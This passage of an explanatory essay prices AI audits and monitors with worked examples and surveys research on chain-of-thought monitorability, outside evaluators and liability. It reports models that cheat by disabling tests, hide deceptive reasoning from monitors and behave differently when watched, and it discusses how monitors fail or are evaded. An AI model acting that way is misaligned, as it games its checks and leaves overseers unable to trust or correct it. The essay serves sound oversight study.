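Kovařík and colleagues describe their examples as basic illustrations and warn against reading too much into them. For instance, their rule of rejecting any system that fails a test does not account for a sound system failing by mistake. A misaligned system may also do harm that the evaluator cannot recognise as harm, which no number of tests will reveal.

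### Training against the monitor

A developer can also weaken a signal by how it trains the model. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment with a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The model sometimes cheated on coding tasks, for example by disabling the tests its code was supposed to pass. According to Kovařík and colleagues, when training penalised the model for showing deceptive reasoning, it eventually learned to hide the signs of this reasoning but kept the original bad behaviour.

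This is a dual effect, and it has a price. Suppose the developer in the release example uses an audit's findings as a training signal. The training reduces the chance of a harmful objective from 5% to 4%, but it also reduces the audit's detection rate from 80% to 30%. The false alarm rate stays at 5%. The developer's expected payoff with the audit, before its fee, falls from 81.25 to

0.96 × 0.95 × 100 - 0.04 × 0.70 × 900 = 66

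The developer has fewer harmful models but is worse off, because it now releases more of them. To make up for the lost detection, the training would have to reduce the chance of harm to below 1.9%. A developer that measured the training's success with the same audit would not notice the problem, because the share of models flagged would fall.

Later work has looked at whether reasoning could become less informative even when nobody trains against a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, calls the monitoring of reasoning promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance, because a model that cannot control what it writes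 while reasoning will have difficulty hiding anything there.

By November the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) examines two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better and models with some newer designs can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

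### A signal that is losing quality

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models before release, has been tracking the same problem. Its *Loss of Oversight* report (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might become harder. In December, the institute followed up with evidence from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

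A developer that relies on a detection rate measured last year may therefore be overpaying for its monitoring and trusting it too much. In the finance model, news about the share goes out of date but the agency's reports remain exact. In AI monitoring, the monitor becomes less accurate, so the developer has to measure its detection rate again for each new model.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Both changes lower the price of an audit. Suppose the chance of a harmful objective falls from 5% to 2% while the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%. The audit's value drops from 31.25 to 4.1, but the expected loss from harmful models that it misses is 9 in both cases. The lower price therefore reflects a less useful audit and doesn't mean that the developer has less to worry about.

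### Limiting what the model can affect

A developer that cannot reliably determine a model's objective can try to make the objective matter less. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who asks an AI which patients need a risky treatment. The AI may be aligned or may try to do as much harm as possible. Each correct treatment is worth 1, each unnecessary one is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment and rejects any advice that contradicts it. Her only other safeguard is to choose what to tell the AI about the patients.

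Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals only a characteristic that singles out 10% of all patients. The AI can get at most that 10% treated. It cannot make a case for treating the other 90%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, and the designer knows that fewer do. For every 1,000 patients, the AI can do at most 100 units of good or 100 of harm. If the characteristic singles out 30% of patients, both limits rise to 300. Revealing more therefore increases the possible harm by as much as the possible benefit.

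The value of finding out whether the AI is aligned also falls, although Fudenberg and Liang do not calculate it. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned AI would achieve the best case and a misaligned AI the worst. Perfect information is then worth 30 per 1,000 patients if the AI can influence 30% of them, and 10 if it can influence 10%. But without any information about the AI, the restriction lowers the expected benefit from 240 to 80, so a risk-neutral designer with these beliefs should not restrict the AI just to save on audits.

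In this example, partial restriction is never strictly the best choice for a designer who takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. She should use the AI fully if she gives more weight to the best case, and tell it nothing if she gives more weight to the worst. The result changes if between a third and two-thirds of patients need treatment, because the AI then has more ways to lie. Suppose 40% need treatment, and the characteristic identifies exactly those patients. A misaligned AI can claim that nobody in this group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. This is consistent with the overall rate of 40%, which the designer knows, so she treats the 60% who don't need it. For some designers, it is then best to reveal a characteristic that singles out just under 20% of patients. The June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe* also lets the designer limit how many patients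 the AI gets treated and how informative its inputs are. The best restrictions on inputs are lopsided. For example, they may allow strong evidence that a treatment will work but not strong evidence that it will do harm.

Restricting a model is more attractive when the developer would otherwise hold it back. In the release example with a 20% chance of a harmful objective, the developer gets 0 without an audit and 40 with one, before the fee. Suppose it can instead restrict the model to the safer work considered earlier, which gains 30 if the model is sound and loses 20 if it is harmful. Restricting the model has an expected value of 20 without an audit, so the most the developer should pay for the audit falls from 40 to 20. Herrmann and colleagues defend this kind of task-by-task delegation. The calculation assumes that the restrictions work, and the developer may need some monitoring to confirm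 that.

### Can the buyer trust the supplier?

Jaimungal and Shi assume that the agency selling the news is honest and exact. A monitor may be neither, especially if it is an AI model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

How much an unreliable monitor is worth depends on when it fails. Suppose the auditing tool in the release example fails on 5% of models and flags nothing when it fails. If the failures are random, the audit's value falls only from 31.25 to 29.7. If the tool fails on exactly the 5% of models that are harmful, the audit is worth nothing. This could happen if the tool uses a copy of the model it is auditing and the copy shares the hidden objective. The tool's overall reliability is 95% in both cases.

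A buyer may also be unable to judge information before she sees it, and once she has seen it she has no reason to pay. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox. One proposed solution is to let a language model inspect the information for the buyer and decide which parts to purchase. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that this is not enough, because a piece of information can look valuable until the buyer learns something else.

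In the paper's example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises her estimate to 40%, but a second fact would then lower it to 20%. Her forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happens. After hearing only the first fact, she expects her score to improve by 0.31 on average. After hearing both, she expects an improvement of only 0.04, so a seller who is paid according to the improvement she expects will withhold the second fact. Given both facts, the 40% forecast scores about 0.05 worse on average than her original 10%. (These averages are not in the paper.) An auditor could mislead a developer in the same way by showing an alarming transcript without its context.

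Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the inspecting model buy information about what is on offer, then information about that, and so on to a fixed depth, keeping everything it has bought for the final decision. They prove that a buyer who does not yet know what sellers will offer expects to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that bases each decision only on information already bought. For training AI systems, they suggest a related scheme that rewards copies of a system for information that improves the evaluator's decision, as judged once all the copies have contributed. This scheme can still fail if a correct claim can be discredited with little effort and answering the rebuttal takes more effort than the reward is worth, because then nobody will make the claim.

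### When the simple price holds, and when it is too low

Many hidden objectives would not make a model react to being watched. A model that flatters users because training rewarded flattery may do so in both tests and real use. The earlier prices still apply in such cases, provided the developer has measured the detection rate on similar ones. There is also some evidence that monitoring works fairly well today. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that current models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. Taylor, who led both AISI reports, personally thinks developers can usually catch models that deliberately misbehave and find hidden goals that researchers have planted and the model is aware of. But he adds that conditions may be unusually easy today compared with what more capable models will bring.

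When a model acts strategically, monitoring can be worth more than the information it provides, because it can also deter misbehavior. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues in which a person hides from an AI whether each task is real or a test. If there are enough tests and the AI does not remember earlier ones, the person does as well as if they knew the AI's objective. Some misaligned systems eventually misbehave, and the rest behave well to avoid being caught.

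Suppose the developer in the release example monitors the model throughout its use, with the usual 80% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, and withdraws any flagged model before it does harm. If the monitor deters no harmful models, it is worth 31.25. If it causes half of them to behave like sound ones, it is worth 38.1. If it causes all of them to do so, it is worth 45, as much as perfect information. A model gains nothing by recognising this monitor, because it has no unwatched occasion to wait for.

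With full deterrence, every alarm would be false. A developer that judged the monitor by its record might ignore its alarms or cancel it, and a harmful model that could tell would then have no reason to behave. Deterrence therefore works only if the developer commits to acting on alarms that are probably false. The developer also has to keep paying for the monitor, because good behavior under full deterrence reveals nothing about the model's objective, and the chance that the model is harmful remains 5%.

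## Whose losses the price counts

A trader who buys a bad share loses her own money. When a developer releases a harmful model, other people may bear most of the loss. So far the developer in the release example has counted the whole 900 as its own. Suppose now that it bears 300 and other people bear 600. Without the audit, releasing the model is worth 80 to the developer. With the audit, it earns

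0.95 × 0.95 × 100 - 0.05 × 0.20 × 300 = 87.25

so the audit is worth only 7.25 to it. To everyone together, the audit is still worth 31.25. The difference of 24 is the expected loss to other people that the audit would prevent. Economists call an effect like this, which falls on people outside the decision, an externality. If the audit costs 20, the developer turns it down, although buying it would leave everyone together 11.25 better off.

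Other people can also gain from a sound model, in which case false alarms harm them too. If users gain 50 on top of the developer's 100, the audit's total value falls to 28.9. The externality would disappear only if users gained about 505, five times the developer's gain.

A developer that bears less of the loss is also more willing to release. It will now accept up to a 25% chance of harm, compared with 10% if it counted every loss. With a prior of 20%, it would release the model without an audit, at an average loss of 100 to everyone combined. The audit is then worth 44 to the developer and 140 to everyone. The audit's earlier value at this prior was 40, because a developer that bore the whole loss would have held the model back even without an audit.

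### Liability, insurance and required monitoring

If the law makes the developer compensate its victims in full, the audit becomes worth 31.25 to the developer, and no official has to judge how good the audit is. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, which the legal economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company worth 300 will pay at most 7.25 for the audit whatever a court orders, and it has no financial reason to treat a loss of 900,000 as worse than a loss of 900. Victims also have to prove that the model caused the harm. If they succeed half the time, a company that can pay in full values the audit at 13.25, so it would not pay 20 for it.

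Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay the victims. An insurer that covers the whole 900 and sets its premium at the expected loss would charge 45 without the audit and 9 with it. The developer saves 36 in premiums and loses 4.75 through false alarms, so the audit is again worth 31.25. But the insurer can offer this discount only if it knows the audit's detection rate, and nobody has measured that rate on real hidden objectives. If it charges every developer 45, the audit doesn't lower the premium, and the developer won't buy it at any price. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent, and a catastrophe could exceed an insurer's entire capital.

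A regulator could instead require monitoring, which works even if the developer has no money and no harm has yet occurred. But it is easier for a regulator to check that a monitor exists than that it works. Suppose the developer must run the single-score audit from the earlier discussion of alarm thresholds but may choose the threshold. If the developer bears 300 of the loss, it will flag a model only when the score multiplies the odds of harm by at least 6.3, although a threshold of 2.1 would be best for everyone. Detection falls from 40% to 9%, and the audit's total value falls from 8.0 to 3.1.

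Basing the standard on results would be better, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Compute is easier to measure. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing, publish a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it. They aim to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the logs would also record which workloads each monitor covers. They recommend publishing through a channel with penalties for false reports, such as financial disclosures. A regulator could then verify how much compute a company uses for monitoring, though not whether anyone acts on the alarms.

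### What the compute would otherwise have earned

A developer that uses compute for monitoring cannot use it for research or customers. The cost of monitoring therefore includes what the compute would have earned in those uses, which may be very different from what the developer paid for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and notes the company's statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Suppose an audit uses compute that the developer rents for 10 but that would have earned 25 from customers. If the audit is worth 31.25 before costs to a developer that bears the whole loss, its net value is 6.25, not 21.25.

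OpenAI's overhead of roughly 20% is also measured in compute, and what the company gives up depends on how else it could have used that compute. Monitoring that can wait, such as a review of the previous day's logs, may be able to run on machines that would otherwise be idle. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdown, 7% of compute is idle, compared with 4% for classifiers that check for misuse and 64% for research that makes models more capable. Monitoring could not use all of the idle 7%, because some of it consists of spare machines and machines that are out of service.

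The private and social costs of compute can differ too. If monitoring displaces research, the developer may fall behind its competitors, which matters a great deal to the company but perhaps very little to anyone else. If slower research is safer, the social cost could be negative.

### Gan's model of a laboratory's compute

Gan analyses a similar choice over a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts. A laboratory divides its compute among three uses:

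capability research + safety research + customers = 100%

At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Capability advances faster with more research compute, but with diminishing returns, so halving the research share slows progress by about 29%. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces every later danger:

hazard = (risk per month at the current capability + risk from gaining capability) × e^(-S)

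The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe, here a permanent loss of human control over AI, occurs if it has not occurred already. Adding up the hazard over the period gives H, and the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 - e^(-H). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same model, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard lasting a year, where H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%.

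In Gan's main scenario, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan also considers a 25% chance. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about 2.1 months' worth. If the additional safety compute is diverted from serving customers and the laboratory uses a disproportionate share of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case. Gan stresses that these figures follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not estimates of the actual risk.

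The compute could also come from capability research. At the allocation Gan examines, this reduces the hazard by 25% more per unit of compute than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each new capability arrives. But it also delays the finished system and everything customers would gain from it. Taking the compute from customers causes a smaller loss if they can use more than 63.5% of all compute once the period ends. Otherwise, some should come from research too. The answer also depends on how compute is divided at the start. In the 2026 accounts of one leading laboratory, at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than paying customers, and with that division, taking compute from research causes the smaller loss.

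The model concerns safety research, not monitoring. It includes no signal about a hidden objective and no option to hold back an AI system, so it can't be used to price an audit. Its case for spending early also depends on research producing lasting knowledge, whereas a monitor protects only while it runs. In the main scenario, three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of capability development, which would be a reason to monitor more heavily later.

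Gan's way of counting costs does apply to monitoring, because the compute used for monitoring also has to come from customers or research. In the model, the last unit of compute that customers receive is worth half as much to them as the average unit, so a developer that valued its monitoring compute at this average would overstate the cost by a factor of two.

### What society would pay

A price that counts everyone's losses must include a value for lives. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million value American policymakers place on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison,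 Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without any appeal to the far future.

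Jones's starting figure gives a rough idea of how large the externality could be, though the paper does not make this calculation. Suppose a monitor reduces every American's risk of death by one in a million. This is worth $10 per person, or about $3.4 billion for a population of 340 million. If the developer is worth $1 trillion and the same catastrophe would destroy it, the monitor saves the developer's owners an expected $1 million. The public value is 3,400 times the private value, without counting anyone outside the United States.

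To price a monitor this way, a developer would have to multiply the value of removing the whole risk by the share of it that monitoring prevents.

### Catastrophe under exponential utility

It might seem enough to put the larger losses into the exponential utility function and calculate a price as before. But for a small chance of a very large loss, the answer depends almost entirely on γ and on the shape of the tail, meaning the probabilities of the most extreme losses. A buyer who faces a loss L with probability p would pay up to

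(1/γ) × ln(1 - p + p × e^(γL))

to remove the risk. Suppose L is 100,000 and p is one in a million, so the expected loss is 0.1.

| γ | Most the buyer would pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001 | 218 |
| 0.0002 | 30,900 |
| 0.001 | 86,200 |

Doubling γ from 0.0001 to 0.0002 multiplies the payment by more than 140, so the price is almost arbitrary for a buyer who is unsure of her γ. The formula also leaves out the buyer's wealth, so it can produce a payment that nobody could afford.

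At the highest value of γ, making the disaster ten times less likely reduces the payment only from 86,200 to 83,900. A buyer like this would pay nearly anything to remove the danger but would gain little from better evidence about how likely it is.

The tail of the loss distribution affects the audit's value even when the average loss is modest. In the release example, a developer with γ = 0.001 pays 56 for the audit if a harmful model always causes a loss of exactly 900. If the loss instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 900, it has about a 5% chance of exceeding 2,700. The developer then holds back even a model that passes the audit, so the audit is worth nothing. With γ = 0.0009, it would pay about 40. Once γ reaches 1/900, or about 0.0011, the expected utility of releasing the model is minus infinity, however small the chance of a harmful objective. With a heavier tail,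 such as the power laws that researchers fit to deaths in wars, this happens at every positive γ.

Jones's rough calculation avoids this problem because the payment is proportional to the risk. Gan's model avoids it by not assigning a value to a catastrophe. Its regulator minimizes the chance of one within a fixed budget, but someone still has to choose that budget.

### When other people see the result

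Jaimungal and Shi's trader receives her information privately. An audit's result may also reach customers, investors and regulators, and their reactions change what the audit is worth to the developer. Suppose the developer bears 300 of the 900 loss, has to publish any flag, and loses 100 in business each time. The audit flags 8.75% of models, so publication costs 8.75 on average, and the audit's value falls from 7.25 to -1.5. The developer would refuse the audit even if it were free. A developer that bore the full 900 would value it at 22.5, even after the publication cost.

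Good news can offset this loss, and if publishing a clear result earned the developer about 9.6, publication would cost it nothing on average. The audit has a negative value only when clear results earn the developer too little, for example because customers had already assumed that the model was safe. Publication also helps other developers, who can look for the same fault. A law that requires companies to publish bad results but doesn't require them to run audits may therefore discourage audits that would benefit society as a whole.

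One way around this is to give outsiders the right to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that METR will do this because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Under the terms of a review by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), the company could have done so, though it made no redactions. A veto weakens even a favourable review, because readers can't know whether the company has suppressed others.

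The right to redact still limits what outsiders can learn. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could speed up other developers. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason may be sound, because publishing the evidence could create an externality of its own by helping competitors move faster.

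OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November, and two of them have described their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company and may explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further condition that lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

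The other account, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes a six-week project for which the nonprofit accepts no payment. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report any refusals. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This spares OpenAI bad publicity about those models but leaves the public without findings about systems that could already do damage inside the company. The unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they could still affect the company's decisions.
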